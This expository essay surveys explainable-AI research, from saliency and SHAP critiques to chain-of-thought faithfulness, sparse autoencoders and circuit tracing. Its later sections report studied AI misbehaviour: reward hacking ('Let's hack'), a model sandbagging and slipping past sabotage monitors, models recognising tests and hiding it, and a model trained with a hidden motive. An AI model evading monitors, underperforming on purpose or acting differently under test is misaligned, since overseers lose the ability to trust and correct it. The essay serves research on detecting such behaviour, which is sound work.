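With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, because the method multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and its baseline. But the signs changed, so pixels that had counted for the answer now often counted against it. Someone who judged the map by eye could easily have missed this.

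Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the similarity between the maps was partly due to the test images. If a picture contains a single centred object, even an untrained network may respond mainly to that object, so similar maps could be correct for both the trained and untrained networks. They built tasks where they knew what the map should show. In one, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the untrained one.

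This shows that guided backpropagation can reveal something about a network, but not that its maps of ordinary photographs do. A map that would have looked the same if the network had learned nothing is not evidence of what the network learned, even if the map happens to be correct.

Yona and Greenfeld also warn that passing the test may mean very little, which researchers sometimes forget. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), a paper on a newer kind of image network, applied the test and found that randomising the weights changed the maps considerably. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", but meaningless speckle calculated from the weights would have changed too.

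### Disguised models and conflicting explanations

Adebayo and colleagues studied networks that nobody had designed to mislead. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed that a dishonest developer could build a discriminatory model that LIME and SHAP explanations make look unbiased. They tested this on data about defendants, communities and borrowers, with models whose decisions depended only on race or sex. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence.

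A regulator who saw only the explanations might approve such a model. The models still discriminated on real cases, so comparing their decisions for different groups would be a better check. Explanations are therefore weakest as evidence when a model's owner has a reason to hide something.

Explanations also conflict when nobody intends to deceive. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One data scientist described a refused loan where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

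To find out how common this is, Krishna and colleagues applied six methods to models trained on four datasets:

- **Defendants.** For a network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods ranked the features in broadly opposite orders for a number of defendants.
- **News stories.** The researchers compared the eleven most important words in each sentence. Most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of them in the same position.
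- **Photographs.** LIME and SHAP shared 95 percent of their top regions. But there was almost no relation between the pixel rankings from integrated gradients and those from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image.

On the COMPAS data, explanation methods agreed more about which features were in the top five than about their order. Some of that agreement was unavoidable, because with only seven features, any two lists of five must share at least three.

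Conflicting explanations can both be true. On the COMPAS data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. We would expect this if they measure different things. Gradients measure the effect of a tiny change in the input, while the methods in the second pair also depend on the input's size or its distance from a baseline. For the loan applicant with one missed payment, the gradient was −0.6 and the integrated gradient was +0.15. Both calculations were correct, and whether the missed payment hurt her depends on what she wants to compare it with.

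Practitioners rarely settle conflicts this way. When Krishna and colleagues showed them pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86 percent of responses they relied on a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do. In *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the difficulty to disagreement among the methods' designers about what an explanation is. Some treated it as a fact about the network that anyone can calculate. Others justified their method by how sensible its pictures looked to people, which is a poor standard, as the edge detector shows.

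*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This may help if it makes the model simpler, because the methods all explain a plain weighted sum correctly. But two methods can agree and both be wrong, and agreement is weaker evidence when developers have trained the model to produce it.

Some conflicts can't be resolved. Suppose applicants' incomes and credit limits rise and fall together so closely that a model can use either. A lender who trains the model twice may get one version that relies on income and an equally accurate one that relies on credit limit. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be true of each version, stay the same after retraining, and put every pair of features in order. If the lender ranks income against credit limit, the ranking must either change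 between versions or be false of at least one. The lender can avoid this only by leaving the two unranked. The proof is four lines long, and the paper includes a version checked in Lean.

The paper suggests fixing this with an ensemble, a collection of models trained for the same task. An ensemble suits a researcher who wants to know which features tend to matter. But an applicant needs to know which features mattered in the particular model that rejected her, so the ranking she is given should change with the model.

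### What SHAP cannot reveal

People often use SHAP and integrated gradients to predict how a model's score would change if one feature went up or down somewhat. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2024, is about such predictions.

Consider two loan models that use only income:

| Income | Score in model A | Score in model B |
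|---|---|---|
| $20,000 (the comparison case) | 0 | 0 |
| $40,000 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| $50,000 (the applicant) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| $55,000 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Income is the only feature, so SHAP and integrated gradients credit it with the whole difference in output between the applicant and the comparison case, which is 0.3 in both models. Yet a $5,000 pay rise would help the applicant under model A and hurt her under model B.

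The theorem extends this to models with many features. It has four conditions:

1. The credits add up to the difference between the score and the average score in the comparison data.
2. If a model simply adds up a separate curve for each feature, each feature gets the credit that its own curve would get alone.
3. The comparison data include values outside the range that the user is asking about.
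4. The possible models are flexible enough to change direction, as model B does. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy the first two conditions. Under these conditions, two models can differ in any way near the applicant and the feature can still receive the same credit in both. So no rule for interpreting the credit is guaranteed to beat random guessing. Someone who ignores the model and answers "rising" 70 percent of the time will be right about 70 percent of rising models and 30 percent of falling ones. These rates add up to 100 percent, and no rule based on the credits can guarantee a higher total.

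Real networks might be easier to interpret than the worst case, which a guarantee has to cover, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They moved a feature up and down by as much as a tenth of its range to learn how the network behaved, then tried to predict this behavior from the explanations. Predictions from SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image results are weaker evidence about heat maps as people normally use them, because the tests concerned single pixels and a doctor asks about whole regions.

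Researchers have relied on the kind of inference that the theorem undermines. A 2021 study of cancer trials took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the trial's result. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that this doesn't follow in general, because a value of zero can also mean that positive and negative effects cancelled out.

The theorem doesn't make SHAP's credits false. In both loan models, the applicant's income does account for a difference of 0.3 from the comparison case. The theorem also doesn't apply to a model that is just a weighted sum, or to gradients when the change in question is small enough. With an additive model, someone could avoid the problem here by looking at the whole curve for income, because they would see it turn downwards.

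The simplest way around the theorem is to run the model again. Entering an income of $55,000 is enough to distinguish model A from model B. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a broader question, whether a model's output depends on ten pixels where a hospital's watermark appears on an X-ray. About 20,000 runs would detect, with no false alarms, more than 90 percent of the models whose output moves by over 1 percent when those pixels change by 5 percent. This assumes that the output can't change too abruptly, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

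### Is a simplification good enough?

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the philosopher Andrés Páez (2020) says it is a mistake to demand that explanations be completely true. He compares a good surrogate to a subway map, which distorts distances and the course of the tunnels but has to get the lines, stations and interchanges right. An engineer can likewise use Newton's physics to understand why a bridge collapsed, even though it is strictly false. Páez borrows a phrase from the philosopher Catherine Elgin and calls such models "true enough" for their purpose.

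Páez adds that users must know where a simplification is accurate and where it isn't. Subway passengers know not to judge walking distances from the map, and the people who drew the map could compare it with the real tunnels. A doctor looking at a LIME explanation usually doesn't know how wide a neighbourhood the software used, and changing the width can reverse the sign of a feature's effect. An explanation without this information doesn't meet Páez's standard.

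Páez's defence is also limited to surrogates that give an overall picture of the model. Páez criticises methods that only relate inputs to outputs, such as LIME, and says that anyone who settles for them is trusting the model "as one trusts a reliable oracle". On this view, trying out different inputs supports only weak generalisations, and real understanding requires some knowledge of how the model works.

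Bilodeau and colleagues' results suggest that Páez is too critical of trying out inputs. An applicant who wants to know whether a $5,000 pay rise would change the decision can find out by running the network once with the higher salary, without any theory of how it works. Páez's criticism is more convincing for wider questions, because a few runs for one applicant reveal little about how the network would treat another.

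Oh defends post-hoc explanations as research tools whose suggestions scientists then check against other evidence. In the main example, Lukas Klein and colleagues trained networks to recognise type 2 diabetes in images of pancreas tissue. Much diabetes research focuses on beta cells, which produce insulin. The explanations of the most accurate network pointed instead to two other kinds of hormone-producing cell and to nerve tissue.

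Klein and colleagues turned what they had noticed in the heat maps into measurable quantities, such as the distance between fat cells and islets, which are clusters of hormone-producing cells. They tested these statistically, allowing for patients' age, sex and body mass index. Islets were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes, which suggested that substances from the fat cells might affect how the islets work.

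The measurements would be valid even if the heat maps had misrepresented the network. So the case is good evidence that explanations can produce useful hypotheses, but poor evidence that they have high fidelity. The measurements also don't show that fat cells harm the islets, since the disease might bring the two closer together.

In reply to Rudin, Oh also argues that it is inconsistent to accept an inspectable model, which only approximates the world, while rejecting an explanation because it only approximates a network. But when a court uses a short rule list, the list shows exactly how the system reached its answer, even if it is wrong about who will be rearrested. A surrogate for an opaque model can be wrong about both who will be rearrested and how the system reached its answer.

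### From the model to the world

Oh sets a limit to this defence in a later paper, *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. Oh and Jin (2026) argue that even a scientist who has a reliable model and an explanation with high fidelity can't conclude that the world works the way the model does. Reliability measures how well the model's answers match what happens, and fidelity measures how well the explanation matches the model. Neither measures whether the model works the way the world does.

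For example, an accurate explanation of a model trained on the pneumonia records described earlier would report that asthma lowers the predicted risk of death, even though intensive care, not asthma, protected those patients.

Oh and Jin argue from three cases. The first involves networks that detected COVID-19 partly from the markers on chest X-rays. Saliency maps correctly highlighted the markers, but they highlighted signs of lung disease in the same way. People could tell that the markers were irrelevant only because they knew what radiologists look for and where the images came from.

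In the second case, the irrelevant clue works everywhere. Suppose sick patients always lie differently from healthy ones, in every hospital that anyone can test. A network that detects posture will then give the same answers as one that detects disease, and further testing won't tell them apart. A sick patient who lay like a healthy person would reveal the difference, but by assumption no such patient turns up. Researchers would have to alter an image or find a ward where staff position everyone the same way, and they would think of doing so only if they already suspected posture.

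Oh and Jin don't emphasise how valuable an accurate explanation would be here. It could show a radiologist that the network relies on posture, which test scores can't reveal, and the radiologist would then know that something was wrong.

The third case involves no irrelevant clues. Suppose a worker stacks logs in rows of one, two, three and so on. One program finds the total by adding the rows one at a time, and another calculates n(n + 1)/2, where n is the number of rows. Both are right for every pile. An accurate account of the second program describes a multiplication that doesn't match any step in how the worker built the pile. A scientist who knew only that her program was always right, and that she had an accurate account of it, couldn't tell whether the program's steps matched the way the pile was built.

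Scientists can build known causes into a model so that its structure has to match the world's. Oh and Jin reply that the scientists supplied that structure themselves, and that the model may still carry out each step differently from the real process. They conclude that an explanation can suggest how something might work, once other evidence makes the suggestion worth taking seriously, but can't establish how it does work. This limit is serious for a biologist but matters much less to a loan applicant, who is asking about the lender's model, not about what makes people repay their debts.

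### When does an explanation count as evidence?

An explanation is evidence about a model only if it would probably have been different had the model been different. People can test this directly, starting with a claim that could turn out to be false. "Income mattered" is too vague to test, but someone can test "This network's output depends on the marker in the corner of the X-ray" by changing the marker and checking whether the output changes.

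The test needs a control because covering part of an image with a grey patch produces a picture unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change just because the patch is strange. The marker swaps in the COVID-19 study avoided this problem, and swaps of random patches served as the control. Another test is to remove the features that an explanation ranks highest, retrain the model and measure how much accuracy it loses. But retraining produces a new model, which may make up for the loss by using related features that the original ignored.

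Methods that involve arbitrary choices, such as the random sample, comparison group or neighbourhood width, need a further check to see whether a different choice reverses the answer. If it does, the explanation should include the choice that produced it or the whole range of answers. When the model's owner would benefit from a favourable explanation, someone independent has to run the tests on real cases.

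A claim about the world also needs evidence from outside the model. Suppose a heat map highlights fat cells in the pancreas. If those cells have a repeatable effect on the network's output, that shows the network uses them. Biologists still have to experiment on the cells themselves to find out whether they damage the islets.

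## Can a network's own words or inner workings show its reasons?

Researchers developed LIME and SHAP for models that return a score or a label. A language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, returns text, so a user can ask it for its reasons. The reply is another post-hoc explanation, and it is usually plausible because the model learned from text in which people explain themselves.

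A network's explanation of its answer is a report if it depends on what produced the answer. The same words would be a rationalisation if they depended only on the answer and on what people usually say to support such answers.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) describes a simple way to catch rationalisations, which is to ask a model whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a coherent-looking argument each time. The paper attributes this to biases in how models answer yes-or-no questions. On this account, the models' arguments, like the stocking shoppers' reasons, fit an answer that bias had produced.

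Other evidence is more favourable. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite a test of 18 leading models in which Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations of themselves help to predict their behaviour. Such explanations are useful, but they may not describe how a model reaches its answers, since a surrogate can also predict those answers well without working the same way.

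### Reasoning written before the answer

An explanation that comes after an answer can't have contributed to it. Models can also write out intermediate steps before answering, in text that researchers call a chain of thought. Given 47 × 86, a model might write that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, then add the two to get 4,042. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and everything it has written is part of the input for the next token. The written 3,760 can therefore affect the final sum.

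Developers now train most leading models to write long chains of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that this training mainly rewards the final answer, so it puts little direct pressure on the reasoning to look good to a reader. Models that exploit a flaw in a test often first write something like "Let's hack". An automated monitor that reads the chain of thought can catch some misbehaviour that the models' actions alone would not reveal.

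Many researchers go further and treat the chain of thought as an explanation of the model. Barez and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, found this in about a quarter of the papers they surveyed, including 16 of 42 on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems. They object that the text often diverges from the process that produced the answer. Davies and Bearman list three ways this can happen, and each needs its own test:

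- **The network settles the answer first.** The written steps then only justify it. Testers plant something that influences the answer and check whether the text mentions it.
- **The text helps, but not through its meaning.** Producing more tokens gives the network more computation, whatever the tokens say. Testers alter or delete steps and check whether the answer gets worse.
- **The wording carries a hidden code.** Testers paraphrase the steps and check whether performance drops, since a paraphrase keeps the meaning but destroys the code.

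### Planting the answer

Davies and Bearman credit the first kind of test to a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Anthropic later used the design on its own models, including in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes the version Anthropic used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

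Testers give the model a question that is too hard for it, along with a clue to the answer. One clue is a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. Others place the answer in made-up data about the question, or in code that appears to grade the model's response. If the model then answers correctly, it presumably used the clue, and the testers check its reasoning for an acknowledgment that it did. Anthropic found that this acknowledgment was often missing, and METR's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched Anthropic's within the margin of error.

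Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that such tests count an incomplete account as a false one. A network does so much at once that any account in ordinary prose has to leave most of it out. On multi-step questions, many of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other tests, over half of them for some models. Models also mentioned hints much more often when they had room to write more.

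The distinction is sound, but some omissions matter more than others. Suppose a model recommends surgery after a page of reasoning about a scan, when the recommendation came from a note in the file recording another doctor's decision. A surgeon who wanted a second opinion would have been misled, even if every sentence about the scan were true.

METR suspected that the clues were too easy. A model can take in the professor's opinion without writing anything down, so there is little reason for the clue to appear in the text. METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one, a programmer's note gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a line of Latin. The line has 54 characters, which makes the answer 4,056, and a model is unlikely to work that out without writing. METR also replaced multiple-choice questions with questions that have whole-number answers, because a model can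 guess between A and B.

For each clue, METR estimated the probability the model gave the right answer when it had to respond immediately. If that probability was 1 percent or less, METR counted the clue as needing written reasoning. Among 21,272 runs with such clues, it found only three in which a model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps of working it out.

This result depends on a lenient standard. In METR's example, a clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". A model could write that it had dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then add 7 and answer 23. This would pass because the model shows the full calculation, even though it gives a false account of where the calculation came from. On the stricter standard, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, models were not reliably faithful even when the clues were hard.

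The lower standard may be enough for someone who only wants to know that something is wrong. METR had another model read the reasoning, without seeing the clue, and judge whether the answer relied on a clue. This detector caught 99.3 percent of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of those that didn't. It did nearly as well with easy clues, which the reasoning often didn't mention. False alarms would still be a problem where misconduct is rare. If 100 of 100,000 runs used a clue, the detector would catch about 99 of them but also wrongly flag about 3,800 others.

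### What a model can do without writing

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons a chain of thought might be informative. A model may need to write down its reasoning to do the task, or it may tend to write it down even when it doesn't need to.

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass information for each token through a fixed number of layers in one direction. A result from a late layer can reach an earlier one only if the network writes it as a token and then reads that token. A calculation with more successive steps than there are layers must therefore pass through the text at some point.

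The argument has limits, which Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. It shows that some of the computation passes through the text, but not that people can understand it there. The incriminating part of the computation could also be short enough to stay inside the network, leaving only the harmless part in the text. A developer could redesign the network to return results to earlier layers without passing them through words.

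By late 2026 the leading models could do noticeably more without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI has seen no sign of hidden codes, so it suggests the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. But Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's statement that the set of tasks Astra can complete with no chain of thought "is greatly expanded", so this limit gives less protection than it did.

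OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks. If those flags depended partly on reading the reasoning, a model that wrote down less of its reasoning would also receive fewer flags. The figure is more convincing alongside tests based only on what a model did.

Google DeepMind says that its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier models but that its reasoning is still legible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes that developers train models to write more informative reasoning. Choosing what to reward is difficult, because penalising reasoning that mentions bad intentions can teach a model to stop mentioning them without changing its behaviour.

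### Features and sparse autoencoders

If the text leaves things out, researchers can look at the network itself. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to find the parts of a network that have identifiable functions and show how they combine. They want to know what happens between input and output, whereas attribution methods such as integrated gradients only relate one to the other.

Individual units are the obvious parts of a network to study, but most of them respond to several unrelated things, probably because networks represent more concepts than they have units. Suppose two units have to represent three concepts. The network could use the outputs (1, 0) for Texas, (0, 1) for capital cities and (0.7, 0.7) for rabbits. The first unit then responds to both Texas and rabbits, and nobody can tell from its output alone which one it is responding to.

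A sparse autoencoder is a second, separately trained network that tries to recover the concepts. It rewrites the units' outputs, called activations, as a sum:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Here h is the list of activations and b is a fixed starting point. Each d is a direction, such as (0.7, 0.7), which researchers call a feature, and each a is how strongly that feature is active. In a common version, training minimises:

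‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction ĥ. The second penalises activity, so the autoencoder represents each set of activations with as few features as it can. For the activations (0.7, 0.7), the features for Texas and capital cities, at 0.7 each, would have a total activity of 1.4, while the feature for rabbits alone would have an activity of 1. The autoencoder therefore uses the rabbit feature, which is wrong if the text was about the capital of Texas. The method assumes that only a few of a network's concepts are active at once.

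Researchers then name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. The name is a person's guess about what the feature tracks, so Wentworth's warning about readable labels applies to it too.

### From Dallas to Austin

A list of active features doesn't show which of them affected the answer. For that, researchers look for circuits, groups of parts that influence one another and the output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced circuits in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They worked in four steps:

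1. They trained a replacement model, in which 30 million features stand in for many of the original units.
2. They ran a prompt through it and recorded an error term wherever its numbers differed from the original's. Nobody can interpret these error terms.
3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the answer, and dropped the weak connections. The resulting diagram is called an attribution graph.
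4. They returned to the original network, suppressed or activated some of the features, and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

In one prompt, the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The network could have memorised the answer, Austin, or first identified the state. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the network gave other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, it produced "Sacramento".

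This is much better evidence than a heat map, because the graph led to a prediction that could have failed. But it doesn't make the account complete. The graph also contained a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, which operated alongside the one through Texas, so the network worked out the state but also partly took a shortcut.

### How a model added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the same model adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the sum at around 92. Another used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct sum.

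The researchers then asked the model how it had reached its answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, and it does give 95, but the tracing had shown the model using a different one. During training, the model had learned to explain addition from people's explanations and had developed a different way of adding, and nothing had required its explanation to match its method.

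The reply is a good justification, because anyone can follow the steps and confirm the sum, but it fails as a report of how the network reached the answer. The same failure would be more serious if a network forecast that a cancer will return. A doctor couldn't check that forecast by working through a sum, and might take a textbook explanation as evidence of what the forecast depended on.

The case is also narrow, because the model answered first and explained later. If it had written out the columns before answering, it might have used them, but a reader couldn't be sure. A commenter on Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes another mathematical example from the same research, in which the model started with the number it was supposed to reach and worked out steps that led there.

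Other networks also add by methods unlike the one taught in school. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. They propose that the models add by rotation, like the hand of a clock. On a dial with ten positions, each step is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Adding these angles gives 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180 degrees. That is position 5, the last digit of 15, found without carrying.

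A model can report some of its internal processing. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small set of internal patterns, each linked to a particular word, that can be active even when the model doesn't write that word. When researchers ask Claude what it is thinking about, its answer matches these patterns, but it is less able to report the rest of its processing. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used the patterns to find reasoning that did not appear in the output.

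So a model's account of itself can reflect its inner workings on some subjects and be a rationalisation on others. The addition features may have been among those the model was less able to report, in which case it could only have drawn on the textbook method. This is a guess, since the researchers traced the sum more than a year earlier with a different technique.

### How much can researchers trace?

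The Dallas and addition cases are successes that Lindsey and colleagues selected. They report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the findings covered only a small fraction of what the network was doing. They found features for a planned rhyme in only about half of the poems they investigated.

Complete accounts exist for much smaller networks. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) shows in detail how small transformers trained only on arithmetic calculate their answers. Even in these networks, when one learned both addition and subtraction, some of its addition circuits came to be used for both.

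People disagree about whether this work can be extended to large models. Amodei, who warned in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that nobody understands these systems, argues in the same essay that many of the risks of AI would be easier to deal with if people could see inside it. The philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argue that explaining a system piece by piece doesn't show how it works as a whole, and that researchers should look for its functional organisation, as biologists do with living things. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that large networks are too complex for an account of their parts that people could grasp. They would rather study patterns at a higher level, as scientists do with other complex systems. *Reverse engineering*, a page from a review of AI safety research, lists their article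 among eight or so critiques and estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work on the problem full time.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It had expected tests built from their features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but mostly they didn't. The autoencoders' reconstructions also kept a substantial error that showed no sign of going away. Disabling one part of a network to see what it does can also mislead researchers, because other parts may compensate and make the disabled part appear to have no function.

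Google DeepMind still considers sparse autoencoders good for discovering things that nobody thought to look for, but its main example of useful work relied on a much simpler method. When Anthropic ran its safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour fell to zero, apparently because the model had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the network's activations on a pair of contrasting prompts, took the difference as a direction for "this is a test", and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misbehaviour then rose to about 8 percent, which showed that the zero was misleading, even though the researchers had only a rough idea of what was happening inside the model.

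Anthropic's team has since moved the same way. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey writes that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how networks work, and now concentrates on safety problems in current models. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, which makes other ways of monitoring it more urgent. The sceptics have so far been right about complete reverse-engineering, but less right about usefulness, because both companies now rely on partial methods to investigate models before releasing them.

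### Translating activations into sentences

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that describes a model's activations in ordinary prose. The method trains one copy of the model to turn a set of activations into a description, and a second copy to turn the description back into activations. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original. After training, the reconstructions captured between 60 and 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

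A good reconstruction shows that the description carries information about the activations, but not that the description is true, because the second copy could learn to decode a sentence in a way that has little to do with its meaning. The researchers therefore tested the descriptions by editing them. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", it usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed rabbits to mice throughout the description, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the network's activations. The couplet then ended in "mouse" or "house" only about half the time.

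The method has also helped researchers find previously unknown faults. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

More worryingly, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while coding, the descriptions showed signs 16 percent of the time that the model had recognised the test, although it never wrote this down. The figure was 26 percent on a popular set of programming problems and under 1 percent in ordinary use. Nobody can check such a description directly against what the model took the situation to be. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked indirectly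 by rewriting the tests to be more realistic, and the signs became less frequent, as they should if the descriptions are accurate.

The descriptions can also be false. One claimed that a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which it didn't. Reading the text is enough to catch an error like this, but an invented claim about the network's reasoning would be much harder to catch. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and tries to confirm them by other means. Like a model's own account of itself, these descriptions are plausible prose written by a language model, and they may not match the network's reasoning. But researchers can test them by intervening on the network.

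### One bad reason, or none?

Anthropic also measured how often the method helps uncover a hidden motive. Its researchers had trained a model to have one, which led to dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An automated investigator without access to the training data uncovered the motive 12 to 15 percent of the time with the method, and less than 3 percent of the time with other tools.

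A positive result from a tool like this is much stronger evidence than a clean one. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models have such a motive, and a tool finds it in 15 of them and never raises a false alarm. Those 15 are then known to have the motive. But 85 of the 985 models with a clean result have it too, so a clean result lowers the chance that a model has the motive only from 10 percent to 8.6 percent. Clean results from ten independent investigations would lower it to about 2 percent, but repeated investigations with the same tool aren't independent. If the tool reads activations from a layer where the motive doesn't show up, it will miss the motive every time.

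If a tool caught 99 percent of cases, one clean result would lower the chance to about 0.1 percent. METR's detector was that sensitive, but METR measured this using clues it had planted itself, in models with little or no reason to conceal them. Korbak and colleagues warn that when a model doesn't need to write out its reasoning, a harmless-looking chain of thought isn't strong evidence of safety.

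Partial access can be enough to test a specific suspicion. If a hospital suspects that a network uses the marker on an X-ray, researchers can look for features that respond to markers, suppress them and see whether the diagnosis changes. A change confirms the suspicion, but if nothing changes, the network may still detect markers through features the researchers didn't find. Marker swaps like those in the COVID-19 study therefore remain the better test.

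It is much harder to show that a network has no bad reasons at all, including ones nobody has thought of. A doctor could read all 56 terms of the pneumonia model, remove the one for asthma, and decide that none of the rest was dangerous. Reading the 30 million features of the replacement model that imitates Claude 3.5 Haiku would take her most of a year at one a second. Even then, she would have read only labels for the replacement model, and its error terms would still be unexplained.

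## Do explanations help people decide when to rely on a model?

A doctor with a patient waiting doesn't need a complete account of how a neural network works, but she has to decide whether to follow its advice in this case. Appropriate reliance means following a model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. An explanation is useful if it helps her tell whether the model is right. But it may only make her trust the model more, which can do harm.

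Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question about 100 patients and gets 80 right. Whenever the doctor overrules it, she gives the opposite answer.

| | Without explanations | With persuasive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the model when it is right (80 cases) | 70 | 76 |
| Follows the model when it is wrong (20 cases) | 8 | 16 |
| Follows the model in total | 78 | 92 |
| Decides correctly | 82 | 80 |

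The explanations lead her to follow the model 14 more times, and in a survey she would probably say that she trusts it more. But the model is wrong in 8 of those 14 cases, so her accuracy falls slightly, to that of the model alone.

If the model had been right 95 times out of 100, the same persuasion would have improved her results, because she would have had few errors to miss. So better decisions overall don't show that explanations help people catch mistakes. To show that, researchers have to report what people do when the model is right separately from what they do when it is wrong.

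### Explanations written by language models

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 Americans difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation written by ChatGPT, links to sources, both, or neither.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
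|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Participants often accepted wrong answers even without explanations because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, so overall accuracy rose from about 45 to 48 percent, but participants would have scored 50 percent by accepting everything. Sources alone raised accuracy more, to about 53 percent, because they made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, although participants clicked on them only about 28 percent of the time.

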